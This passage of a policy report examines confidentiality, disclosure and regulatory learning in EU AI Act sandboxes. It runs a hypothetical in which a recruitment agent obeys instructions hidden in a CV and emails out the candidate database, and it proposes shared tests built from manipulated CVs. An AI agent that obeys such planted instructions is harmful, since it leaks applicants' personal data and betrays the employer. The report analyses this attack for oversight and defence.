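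| Results that include failures | The Airlock reports give counts and rates | The exit report must cover results, but the Act sets no minimum number of tests |

Singapore's testers were independent of the companies. The companies in the Airlock tested their own systems, but their public results were more informative because the published case studies included methods and failure rates. A European authority should ask for both independent testers and published methods and failure rates, and the sandbox plan is the natural place to do so.

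The shadow run is probably the most valuable technique to copy for agents, and the hardest to adapt. The recruitment agent could process an employer's real applications alongside the recruiters, with its email and calendar disconnected. The testers would see how it ranks candidates and which messages it would send, without any candidate receiving one. The test would still process personal data. The AI Act also requires consent from the subjects of a real-world test, and it is unclear whether the candidates would count as subjects when the agent's output cannot affect them.

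TORTUS AI's system finishes its task once it has written the note, so a shadow run can cover all of it. But an agent's later steps depend on how people respond to its earlier ones. If the agent drafts an interview invitation that nobody receives, no candidate will reply that Tuesday is impossible, so the testers cannot see how the agent would handle that reply. They would have to invent one, or test this step with candidates who have agreed to take part.

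## What stays confidential, and who sees the results?

Britain's medicines regulator published figures on how often TORTUS AI's medical notes contained unsupported statements. In an EU sandbox, the maker of a recruitment agent could keep similar figures from the public, and probably from the Commission, by not agreeing to their disclosure.

### The rules on access

Article 78 of the AI Act sets the general rule on confidentiality. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78* binds the Commission, market surveillance authorities, notified bodies and anyone else involved in applying the Act, so even an engineer whom a sandbox authority hires for a week must keep a start-up's secrets. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy, also titled *Article 78*, lists what they must protect. The list starts with trade secrets and source code, and also includes national security, legal proceedings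 and the effective implementation of the Act.

Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for their work. A sandbox authority can easily justify asking for the recruitment agent's instructions and logs, which it needs to explain a failure, but would struggle to justify asking for the start-up's customer list.

A critique on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 favours companies because regulators can disclose information only where strictly necessary, while companies can claim secrecy with little evidence. The first point seems to misread the article, which applies "strictly necessary" to what authorities request, not to what they disclose. The second is more convincing, because Article 78 contains no procedure for challenging a doubtful secrecy claim. The article does preserve the authorities' rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, which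 matters when a test reveals a danger.

Under Article 57(8), the Commission and the AI Board may read an exit report only if the provider agrees, and publishing it requires the explicit agreement of both the provider and the authority. The table combines these rules with the rest of Article 57, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, and with Article 77 on authorities that protect fundamental rights.

| Who | What they can see | Main condition |
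|---|---|---|
| Participant | Exit report, and the written proof on request | None |
| Sandbox authority | The work in the sandbox, and further information it requests | Requests must be strictly necessary |
| Data protection authority | The parts of the project within its remit | The system processes personal data |
| Authorities that protect fundamental rights | Documentation on high-risk systems, and parts of a project within their remit | They must keep it confidential |
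| Market surveillance authority | Exit report and written proof | Usually, the provider relies on them |
| Notified body | Exit report and written proof | The provider submits them, or the authority involves the body in the project |
| AI Office | Notices of suspension, and annual reports | As part of the Commission, it needs the provider's agreement to read an exit report |
| AI Board and other member states | Annual reports, and exit reports through the Board | The provider agrees to share the exit report |
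| Researchers and the public | Annual reports or abstracts of them, and exit reports | The provider and the authority both agree to publish the exit report |

Researchers have no better access than anyone else. The annual reports must cover incidents and lessons learnt, but the first isn't due until a year after a sandbox opens, and an authority can publish an abstract instead of the whole report.

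The need for agreement will probably distort what outsiders see. Suppose 20 companies test their agents thoroughly and ten find a serious fault. If nine of the ten companies that found none agree to publication, and three of the other ten do, the public gets 12 reports. Three describe a serious fault, so a reader would conclude that a quarter of the agents had one, when half did. The Commission would get the same false impression if companies made the same choices about sharing reports with it.

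### The 2025 draft and the adopted rules

The European Commission's draft of December 2025 would have given companies less control. If the participant agreed to publication, the authority had to publish the exit report without undue delay, losing the veto it has under the Act. The authority could also publish non-confidential "relevant key findings" from the report, and the draft did not require the participant's agreement for this. The draft treated information as available for disclosure unless the sandbox plan marked it as confidential.

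This presumption had a practical weakness because the company and the authority write the plan before anyone knows what the tests will show. A company with a good lawyer would mark all test results as confidential on the first day, while an inexperienced start-up might mark nothing. The draft contained no procedure for rejecting an excessive confidentiality claim.

In its *Formal comments on the draft Commission Implementing Regulation* of March 2026, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) asked for clearer rules on publication. The draft left unclear whether an authority could publish key findings only if the participant had refused to publish the full report. The EDPS also noted that the draft required authorities to publish their annual reports, whereas the Act lets them publish abstracts.

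The preamble to the adopted regulation, which Europalov reproduces, seems to support publication. Unlike the draft preamble, it calls for "a wide dissemination of the outcomes" to benefit other participants and the wider market. Published reports should appear in at least one official EU language, if possible one that many foreign providers understand. The preamble also repeats that authorities should respect confidentiality under Article 78.

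The adopted preamble does not mention the presumption of disclosure, or any power to publish key findings without the company's agreement. The draft preamble did not mention them either, even though the draft articles contained both, so their absence is only weak evidence that the Commission dropped them. Even if it kept them, an implementing regulation cannot override the Act's own rules on confidentiality and agreement. A cautious authority would therefore write into the sandbox plan exactly what it may disclose, to whom and when.

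### Reasons for secrecy

A start-up that rents its model may own little besides its agent's instructions and tools and its knowledge of how the agent fails. A detailed exit report could give competitors the results of a year's work. But competitors can learn much less about how the company built an agent from its failure rate than from its instructions.

The company might still claim the failure rate as a trade secret. EU law protects information that has commercial value because it is secret, and a damaging test result arguably qualifies. Article 78 refers to exceptions in trade secret law, including one for revealing wrongdoing in the public interest. A fault that a company finds in its own unreleased agent is hardly wrongdoing, so that exception would seldom justify disclosing the result.

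Some details are also dangerous to publish. If a report quotes the exact hidden instruction that moves a CV to the top of the ranking, applicants will copy it. A general description of the weakness is less useful to them, though a skilled attacker could probably work out the instruction from it.

Publishing results may also make companies less open with officials. The start-up has to agree to the sandbox plan, and if it expects bad results to become public, it may propose meetings instead of 1,000 test runs. It may also keep quiet about a weakness it already suspects, or not apply at all. Authorities have similar worries about one another. According to the European Commission's *Recital 167*, the confidentiality rules are meant to ensure "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities at national and EU level.

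This last argument is serious in a voluntary programme, but it doesn't justify complete secrecy. TORTUS AI and AutoMedica took part in Britain's AI Airlock, and the regulator published failure rates under their names. But both companies' safeguards had fairly good results, so their example may not reassure a company that expects to do badly.

### Reasons for disclosure

Many lessons from testing apply beyond one product. The EDPS gives the example of hallucination and bias in large language models, which affect many sectors. It warns that a sandbox limited to one sector could observe "only the surface manifestation of a risk" and miss the cause. An authority that sees only recruitment agents might treat an agent's obedience to hidden instructions as a problem with CVs. If it could also read a report on an insurance claims agent, it might see that both products had inherited the problem from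 the same model. CybeRights's (2026) policy note also treats failure cases as central to the evidence sandboxes should produce.

Publication also lets outsiders check officials' claims. The executive summary of the first AI Airlock report made a stronger claim about over-reliance on an X-ray system than the detailed account supported. Readers could notice this only because the regulator had published both. If an authority running an EU sandbox described a test of 50 similar CVs as thorough, independent researchers could not challenge that description without seeing the method.

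Finally, a company that repairs its own agent does not protect other companies' customers. This matters most when the fault comes from a model that many companies license.

### A dangerous flaw in the underlying model

Suppose the start-up's testers hide a short instruction in an invented CV, and in 30 of 50 attempts the agent emails the whole candidate database to an address in the CV. The engineers then give the same model different instructions and a simple file tool, with none of the start-up's code, and it still sends the files away. The weakness evidently comes from the model, which hundreds of other agents may also use.

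The start-up and the sandbox authority already know about the fault, as does the data protection authority if it is taking part. The Act gives the sandbox authority a clear duty to inform the AI Office only if it suspends the testing or the project. If the start-up fixes the fault by removing the agent's permission to send attachments, the project can continue without a suspension, and nobody has to warn the AI Office, even if many other agents have the same fault.

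If the authority halts the tests for two days while the start-up changes the permissions, Article 57 appears to require it to notify the AI Office, since the article covers temporary suspensions as well as permanent ones. The draft made this unclear by switching from "suspension" to "termination" in the sentence on informing the AI Office. The EDPS asked the Commission to clarify that both kinds of suspension require a notice.

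The rules on serious incidents don't fill the gap. Article 73 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems on the EU market to report a serious incident within 15 days at most (Better Regulation, *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*). The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the purpose as an "early warning system" for market surveillance authorities. But the recruitment agent is not yet on the market, and it has harmed nobody because the applicants are invented. If the same thing happened in a real-world test, the start-up would probably have to report a serious incident. Data protection law would also normally require the company responsible for the data to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours.

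Several people are allowed, but not required, to pass the warning on. The start-up should tell the model's supplier at once, because only the supplier can change how the model was trained. It should first check whether its contract restricts what it may tell others about the model. It can also complain to the AI Office. The Commission's rules on model evaluations and fines, in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), mention complaints from companies that build on another company's model. If the Commission opens proceedings because of such a complaint and finds no grounds for a fine, it must let the complainant comment before closing the proceedings. But a complaint has to allege that the supplier broke the law, and a weakness in a model doesn't prove that.

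It is less certain whether the sandbox authority can warn the AI Office without the start-up's agreement. The better reading seems to be that it can, because Article 57(8) protects the exit report as a document, while Article 78 leaves authorities free to exchange a warning about a danger. The start-up could argue that Article 57(8) would be pointless if officials could pass on the report's contents by telephone. The authority could describe the model, the type of attack and the success rate without naming the start-up or revealing its instructions.

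The AI Office could respond to such a warning with a formal evaluation, in which the Commission can demand access to a model's source code and weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The Commission can also make the supplier switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

The makers of other agents, the employers that use them and the people who apply for jobs may never find out about the fault. Their best chance of hearing about it is from the model's supplier. Margoni and King (2026) describe the Act's disclosure rules for general-purpose models as tiered, with different information for different readers. One tier is documentation of a model's limitations for companies that build on it. A supplier could satisfy this requirement with a general sentence about malicious instructions and leave out the attack that worked in 30 of 50 attempts. It might also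 fix the fault only in its next model, leaving companies that had stayed on the old version for stability exposed.

### Sharing part of the results

Confidential sharing between authorities is the best first step in this case because it is quick and reaches officials who can act, and Article 78 binds the recipients too. The AI Office and any authority that supervises agents on the same model would need to know at once, but there is little reason to send the attack itself to all 27 member states. The EDPS suggested clearer rules on mutual assistance and consultation between sandbox authorities and other bodies, including data protection authorities. The adopted preamble partly addresses this by involving authorities that protect fundamental rights where appropriate, but it describes no procedure for an urgent warning.

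Confidential warnings don't help other developers, though, so someone eventually has to publish. Security researchers who find a fault in ordinary software often give its maker about 90 days to fix it before they publish. A sandbox plan could set a similar deadline. The countdown should start when the supplier receives the warning, not when it fixes the fault, because developers may never entirely stop models from obeying hidden instructions. The supplier is not a party to the plan, so it should also have a chance to comment before the authority names its model.

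The report could leave out the wording of the attack and the start-up's instructions, but without the model's name it would lose most of its value to other developers. To prevent excessive cuts, authorities could borrow from the Commission's rules on proceedings against model providers, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. The Commission may require a company to justify each claim of secrecy, supply a redacted version and briefly describe every deletion. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the information as non-confidential. It can also disclose information where there is an overriding interest, after giving the company a week to object. A ten-person start-up would need a simpler procedure, perhaps a single page of reasons.

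Pooled statistics reveal less about individual companies and could help authorities detect problems that none would recognise alone. Suppose a model causes a harmful act in one of every 1,000 runs, and ten authorities each test an agent built on it 300 times. Each authority has a 26 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure, and might dismiss it as a fluke. Together, they have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, and would expect three. Pooling works only if the tasks are similar and the authorities count failures in the same way.

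The figures would have to cover several countries to keep companies anonymous. Spain named all 12 systems it selected for its pilot, and only two were in employment, so readers could trace a Spanish failure rate for recruitment products to one of two companies. The AI Office could compile figures for the whole EU. According to Uuk, the Office already gave the AI Act Advisory Forum an overview of incidents in November 2026. But pooled figures come out slowly, and an employer can't tell from an average whether its own agent is affected.

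Mandatory disclosure would be the most reliable option because it wouldn't depend on goodwill. The existing incident rules are a poor model because they generally apply after harm, and a sandbox is supposed to find faults before then. A better trigger would be a dangerous failure that the testers have reproduced outside the participant's product, as the engineers did with the simple file tool. The authority would then have to inform the AI Office and the supplier within a few days, whether or not it had suspended the project.

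Such a duty could discourage some companies from testing, or from investigating why a test failed. Leaving the participant's name out of the warning would reduce that risk, since the fault is largely the supplier's. An authority could introduce the duty now as a condition in its sandbox plans, but companies might then prefer a country that doesn't impose it. The AI Board could prevent this by including the duty in its common template, which authorities may depart from only where strictly necessary.

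## Do the findings change standards or oversight?

If the AI Office does receive a warning about the model behind the recruitment agent that emailed out its candidate database, its officials can respond in several ways, but the AI Act requires very little of them.

The table combines Articles 57 and 58, on sandboxes, with the Act's general provisions on guidelines, market surveillance, standards and review.

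| Route | Who must act | Who may act | Deadline or duty to reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual reports | The sandbox authority reports to the AI Office and AI Board | The Commission uses the reports "where appropriate" | From one year after opening, then yearly; no duty to reply |
| Shared tests | No particular body | Any authority may build or reuse one | None |
| Guidance | The Commission updates its guidelines when it considers this necessary | Member states may ask for an update; the Board may revise its templates | None |
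| Conformity assessment | Notified bodies take sandbox documents favourably into account | The provider may submit them | None |
| Market surveillance | An authority evaluates a system on the market if it has sufficient reason to suspect a risk | Authorities and the Commission may propose joint investigations | The provider has at most 15 working days to correct a non-compliant system |
| Harmonised standards | No particular body | Standards organisations may take part in sandboxes | None for sandbox findings |
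| Revision of the Act | The Commission evaluates the Act | The Commission may propose changes for Parliament and Council to decide | August 2029, then every four years |

### Annual reports

Each sandbox authority must report every year until its sandbox closes, and then submit a final report. Under Article 57, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, the reports cover results, incidents, lessons learnt and, where relevant, recommended changes to the Act or to the Commission's rules under it. An authority that found the Act's robustness requirement too vague for agents could explain why in its report and recommend a change. But the Commission could set the recommendation aside without answering it.

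The reports are also slow. If a state opens its sandbox on 2 August 2027 and the start-up's engineers find the fault that November, the authority doesn't have to report it until August 2028. By then the supplier may have replaced the model, and agents built on the new one may have the same fault.

The CybeRights Center policy note suggests a remedy that needs no change in the law. Authorities would report regularly to the Board's subgroup on sandboxes instead of waiting for a group of projects to finish. The note also proposes a European repository of results and a database that links each project to the articles of the Act it examined. An official about to test a recruitment agent could then look up Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and find earlier tests of hidden instructions. The Board would publish periodic analyses of the collection, as the Article 29 Working Party,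 a former body of EU data protection authorities, did in its field.

The repository's usefulness would depend largely on what authorities put into it. An entry such as "one robustness issue, resolved" would not help another authority, whose engineers would need the model's name and version, the type of attack, the number of runs and failures, and the repair that worked.

### Tests that other authorities can reuse

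The EU AI Act's *Article 58 Detailed Arrangements For, and Functioning Of, AI Regulatory Sandboxes* requires the Commission's rules to ensure that sandboxes "facilitate" the development of tools for testing and benchmarking qualities such as accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. This doesn't oblige an authority to build any particular test or to use one from another country. A test may still be more useful to the next authority than a written lesson, because the authority's staff can run it on the agent they are assessing.

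A test for a known fault can be small. Suppose the authority packages 50 manipulated CVs with a fake mail server. If another agent obeys the instructions planted in such CVs 5 per cent of the time, 50 independent runs have a 92 per cent chance of revealing at least one failure. A short program can grade the runs by checking whether any outgoing message contained the database. Authorities could test 40 agents with 2,000 runs in total. Ruling out rare failures in a single agent would take more runs than that.

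However, shared tests become less useful over time because developers can fix their agents for the published examples alone. It would be better for the authorities to publish the method with a few samples and exchange the rest confidentially. They would also have to keep adding new material. Participants in the workshop behind the CybeRights Center note reported that synthetic test data was sometimes insufficient in actual experiments.

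### What Spain's guides took from its pilot

Officials can change guidance faster than laws because guidance doesn't need a parliamentary vote. Spain is the clearest European example of a pilot informing guidance. It published 16 compliance guides in December 2025, after participants had tried early versions.

The pilot ran until June 2026, so the published guides could not include anything learned in its last six months. AESIA could add those lessons in its planned update. It is also hard to trace a recommendation to a particular project. A reader would need to compare the early drafts with the published guides and see what participants reported in between.

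Use of the guides is just as hard to measure, because a company that follows one doesn't have to tell anybody. Other member states can use the guides too, but don't have to. AESIA could get a rough idea fairly easily by asking applicants to its next sandbox which guides they had used and where the advice hadn't helped.

At EU level, the AI Board can revise its templates and is to evaluate the sandboxes with the Commission. Neither Article 57 nor the preamble to the Commission's detailed rules, reproduced by Europalov, sets a date for the first evaluation.

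### Conformity assessment and market surveillance

A notified body that reads one company's exit report will later assess other companies' products. If it had seen a telephone assistant misunderstand confused patients in a sandbox, it would probably ask the next manufacturer how its assistant handles such patients, though it would have to do so without revealing the first company's secrets. This informal way of passing on findings could work well for medical devices, but it would rarely apply to AI recruitment agents, whose makers normally assess their own products.

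Market surveillance authorities have the strongest powers, because they can order changes. Under Article 79, an authority must evaluate a system on the market when it has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk. If the problem extends beyond one country, the authority must inform the Commission and the other member states. When an authority restricts a product and nobody objects within three months, the other states must also take appropriate measures against that product.

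These duties apply to individual products rather than to types of fault. If the authority restricts one recruitment agent, a rival agent built on the same model stays on sale until somebody evaluates it. A sandbox test of one company's agent arguably gives "sufficient reason" to evaluate another's if both use the same version of the model and can send email. The test would not prove that the rival agent breaks the law, since its maker may have blocked outgoing attachments.

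Under Article 74, market surveillance authorities and the Commission can propose joint investigations into specific categories of high-risk systems that present a serious risk in at least two member states. The AI Office coordinates these investigations. Recruitment agents built on the same model could be one such category. This is probably the best existing way for one agent's failure to prompt checks on similar agents, but an official has to propose the investigation, and it covers only systems already on the market.

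### European standards

A harmonised standard could reach far more companies than a sandbox. If a standard included a test for hidden instructions, many makers of high-risk agents would run the test to gain the presumption of conformity.

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, write the standards through a joint AI committee called JTC 21. In 2023 the Commission asked them for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity, by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. None of the ten subjects is specific to agents, so a test for agents would have to go into one of the general standards, such as the one on robustness. EU bodies are at an even earlier stage with agents. In November 2026, agents were still only a possible future subject for the AI Act Advisory Forum.

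The standards committee has no duty to consider sandbox results. Article 58 requires the Commission's rules to ensure that sandboxes make it easier for standards organisations to take part, and the preamble to those rules adds "where appropriate". A committee member may therefore get to watch a test. An authority can also approach its national standards organisation, which sends experts to the European committees. Czechia would probably find this easiest because it has chosen its standards agency to run its sandbox.

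The CybeRights Center note describes another possible route, a CEN/CENELEC Workshop Agreement. Interested parties can negotiate one with less procedure than a full standard requires, and if it attracts enough support, it can feed into the work of the JTC 21 committee. The note proposes this for a standard on how organisations record and exchange regulatory lessons, modelled on existing management standards. Authorities could use the same procedure for a common agent test. This would give the committee a draft that several countries had already tried, although a workshop agreement would not give companies a presumption of conformity.

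Attackers change their methods faster than committees write standards, so a standard that contained a fixed set of 50 CVs would soon be out of date. Standards should instead require developers to test against known types of manipulation and refer to a regularly updated list.

### Revision of the Act

As adopted in 2024, the Act requires the Commission to report on its overall evaluation of the Act by 2 August 2029 and every four years after that. A sandbox that opens on the last permitted day will probably have submitted only one annual report when the Commission drafts its 2029 evaluation. Lessons that come too late for that evaluation could be left out until the next scheduled one in 2033.

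The Commission can act sooner. It reviews the list of high-risk uses every year and can add uses within the existing areas without a full legislative procedure. It can also propose an amendment at any time. The 2026 amendment took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, but its postponement of the high-risk requirements was not based on any sandbox finding.

### Has a sandbox ever changed a rule?

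The Philippine central bank's guidelines on electronic money, which followed its mobile money pilots, are still one of the clearest cases of pilot findings changing regulation. But the bank both supervised the pilots and wrote the rules. An AI sandbox authority can write national guidance but cannot amend the AI Act or a European standard, so it has to persuade another institution to act on any lesson about those.

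The evidence is thinner for recent European programmes. The European Blockchain Sandbox brought together innovators, regulators and legislators for 20 cross-border dialogues a year between 2023 and 2026, according to Leaders League's *Bird & Bird, OXYGY and the European Commission publish final Best Practice Report*. The dialogues covered laws including the AI Act and those on data protection and financial services, and the organisers published their advice in a best-practice report. A best-practice report does not change a rule, and the organisers have an interest in presenting the programme as a success.

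According to the CybeRights Center note, many sandboxes have led regulators to update and clarify their guidance rather than relax rules. This is plausible and consistent with Spain's guides, but the note gives no examples. Britain's AI Airlock has produced recommendations for guidance rather than changes to it. There seems to be no documented case yet of a European AI sandbox's test results changing a law or technical standard.

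### Better rules, weaker rules or unstable rules?

Supporters of regulatory learning start from the Act's open wording. For example, the Act requires representative training data and effective human oversight, but a developer cannot tell from the text how many of an AI system's wrongful rejections a recruiter must catch for oversight to count as effective. The CybeRights Center note argues that practical experience has to settle such questions.

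Sandboxes can also show where laws conflict. The contributors mention a national pilot that combined telecommunications, data protection and innovation authorities, and was most useful for revealing where the rules overlap or conflict. The recruitment agent could easily run into such a conflict. Its maker needs detailed logs to explain a rejection, but those logs contain applicants' personal data, which the maker may not keep for longer than necessary. A supervised test could establish which records an investigator needs, and an authority could then write guidance that satisfies both laws.

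The same contributors warn that lessons are wasted unless EU policymakers are prepared to act on them. They have good reason to worry, since the legal routes allow the AI Office to leave even a well-documented finding unanswered. They also insist that cost or difficulty alone does not justify lowering a requirement. They distinguish simplification, which makes a rule clearer, from relaxation, which weakens it. If recruiters in a test approve rejections without reading them, the authority should look for a better approval procedure before anyone proposes dropping human oversight.

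One contributor would let almost any sandbox result inform policy, but would never let failed cases support relaxing or simplifying rules. This seems too strict, because a test can fail either because the agent is unsafe or because a rule requires something that doesn't make anyone safer. Suppose a sandbox plan has recruiters approve every calendar entry, and this tires them so much that they miss more wrongful rejections. Removing that step would improve oversight. To justify removing it, testers would have to compare how many wrongful rejections recruiters miss with and without it, since the company's complaint about the workload would prove nothing about safety.

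*Testbed Europe*, a September 2026 post on the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, raises a different objection. It argues that the Act creates a permanent infrastructure for experiments, which determines "whose knowledge counts" and who bears the uncertainty of new technology, and that this makes the Act less stable. The argument relies partly on provisions that connect sandboxes to rule-making, including the authorities' power to recommend revisions in their annual reports.

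So far, sandboxes have had little chance to destabilise anything. By the post's own account, much of the system is not yet operating, which limits any claim about its effects. The EU amended the Act substantially before any sandbox required by the Act had submitted an annual report. The Commission does not have to follow the reports, so the greater danger for now seems to be that useful lessons will be lost.

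The concern about whose knowledge counts is more convincing. Companies choose whether to apply, and they negotiate the sandbox plan, while job applicants do neither. Authorities may therefore hear much more about the cost of logging than about what happens to people whom an agent wrongly rejects. The CybeRights contributors recommend giving affected groups money, accessible information and enough time to take part. Frequent changes to guidance could also burden small companies, which may have to rebuild an approval step they finished only months before. Authorities could reduce that burden by issuing updates on a fixed date each year, except for dangerous faults.

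### The Council recommendation of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, EU member states agreed on a recommendation about regulatory sandboxes in general. The European Commission had earlier planned to put a standard legal definition and basic principles for sandboxes into the European Innovation Act, a proposed law. In September it presented common principles as a separate Council recommendation, which is not binding, so member states face no penalty for ignoring it.

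The recommendation addresses shared learning more directly than testing. According to The Brussels Times' report on the Council's statement, the recommendation includes guidance for member states and the Commission on collecting and analysing the results of experiments, promotes the exchange of experience, and encourages joint guidance on how to evaluate sandboxes. Authorities should have procedures for ending experiments that fail or could cause harm, and states that run a sandbox together should agree on how to share responsibilities. The Council invites member states to apply these measures as soon as possible.

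The Commission's proposed recommendation may have little direct effect on AI sandboxes. The Commission's press release, reproduced in Europalov's *Rekommandasjon om felles regler for å støtte europeisk innovasjon* (2026), describes a framework for areas "not yet covered by EU legislation". The AI Act already has its own sandbox rules, so its sandboxes largely fall outside that framework. The recommendation would also allow temporary exemptions from legal requirements, which are not the main thing AI Act sandboxes offer.

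Joint guidance on evaluation could still help AI authorities, who have no established method for finding out whether a sandbox made products safer. The CybeRights contributors point out that the EU has extended sandboxes across many areas of law without much replicable proof of their effects. 1848.nl's *Fiche* (2026), a Dutch government note on the proposal, records that the Commission did not draw up an impact assessment for this recommendation either.

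Divissenko is more optimistic and sees a chance to build a shared European innovation culture from the bottom up. That could help if officials in different countries get used to sharing results from failed tests as readily as from successful ones. But the recommendation also includes keeping burdens on states low, which may equally encourage them to share short, positive summaries.

### From one failure to a check on similar agents

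Under the present rules, the recruitment agent's failure would lead to a check on all similar agents only if several people did more than the Act requires. The start-up's testers would have to reproduce the fault outside their own product and save the test in a form others can run. The sandbox authority would have to send the test to the AI Office without waiting for its annual report.

The AI Office would then need an official whose job is to decide, within perhaps two weeks, whether other agents are likely to have the fault. That official should have to explain the decision to the sandbox authority, even if no further action is necessary. The Board could agree to this procedure without amending the Act, although member states would find it hard to enforce.

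Someone would also have to find the similar agents. The model's supplier knows its customers, but may not know which of them sell recruitment products. The EU database of high-risk systems would help more if each entry named the underlying model. Officials should define similarity by what an agent can do as well as by its purpose. An AI agent for insurance that reads strangers' documents and sends email is more exposed to this attack than a recruitment tool that only ranks CVs.

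Next, the market surveillance authorities would have to agree on a joint investigation, then either run the same test on each agent or have its maker run it under supervision. They would have a stronger legal basis for testing agents released after the high-risk requirements begin in December 2027. For older, exempt agents, they would have only their general power to act on systems that present a risk. For agents still in development, an authority could add the test to its sandbox plans, but makers outside a sandbox would run it only if a standard or customer called for it, or if they chose to out of caution.

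The check would have to continue after the first round, because a new model could bring the weakness back. The supplier could run the test before each release, which would be far more efficient than leaving 40 companies to find the problem separately. Each company would still have to test its own agent, because the damage depends on whether that agent can open the candidate database and send it to a stranger.
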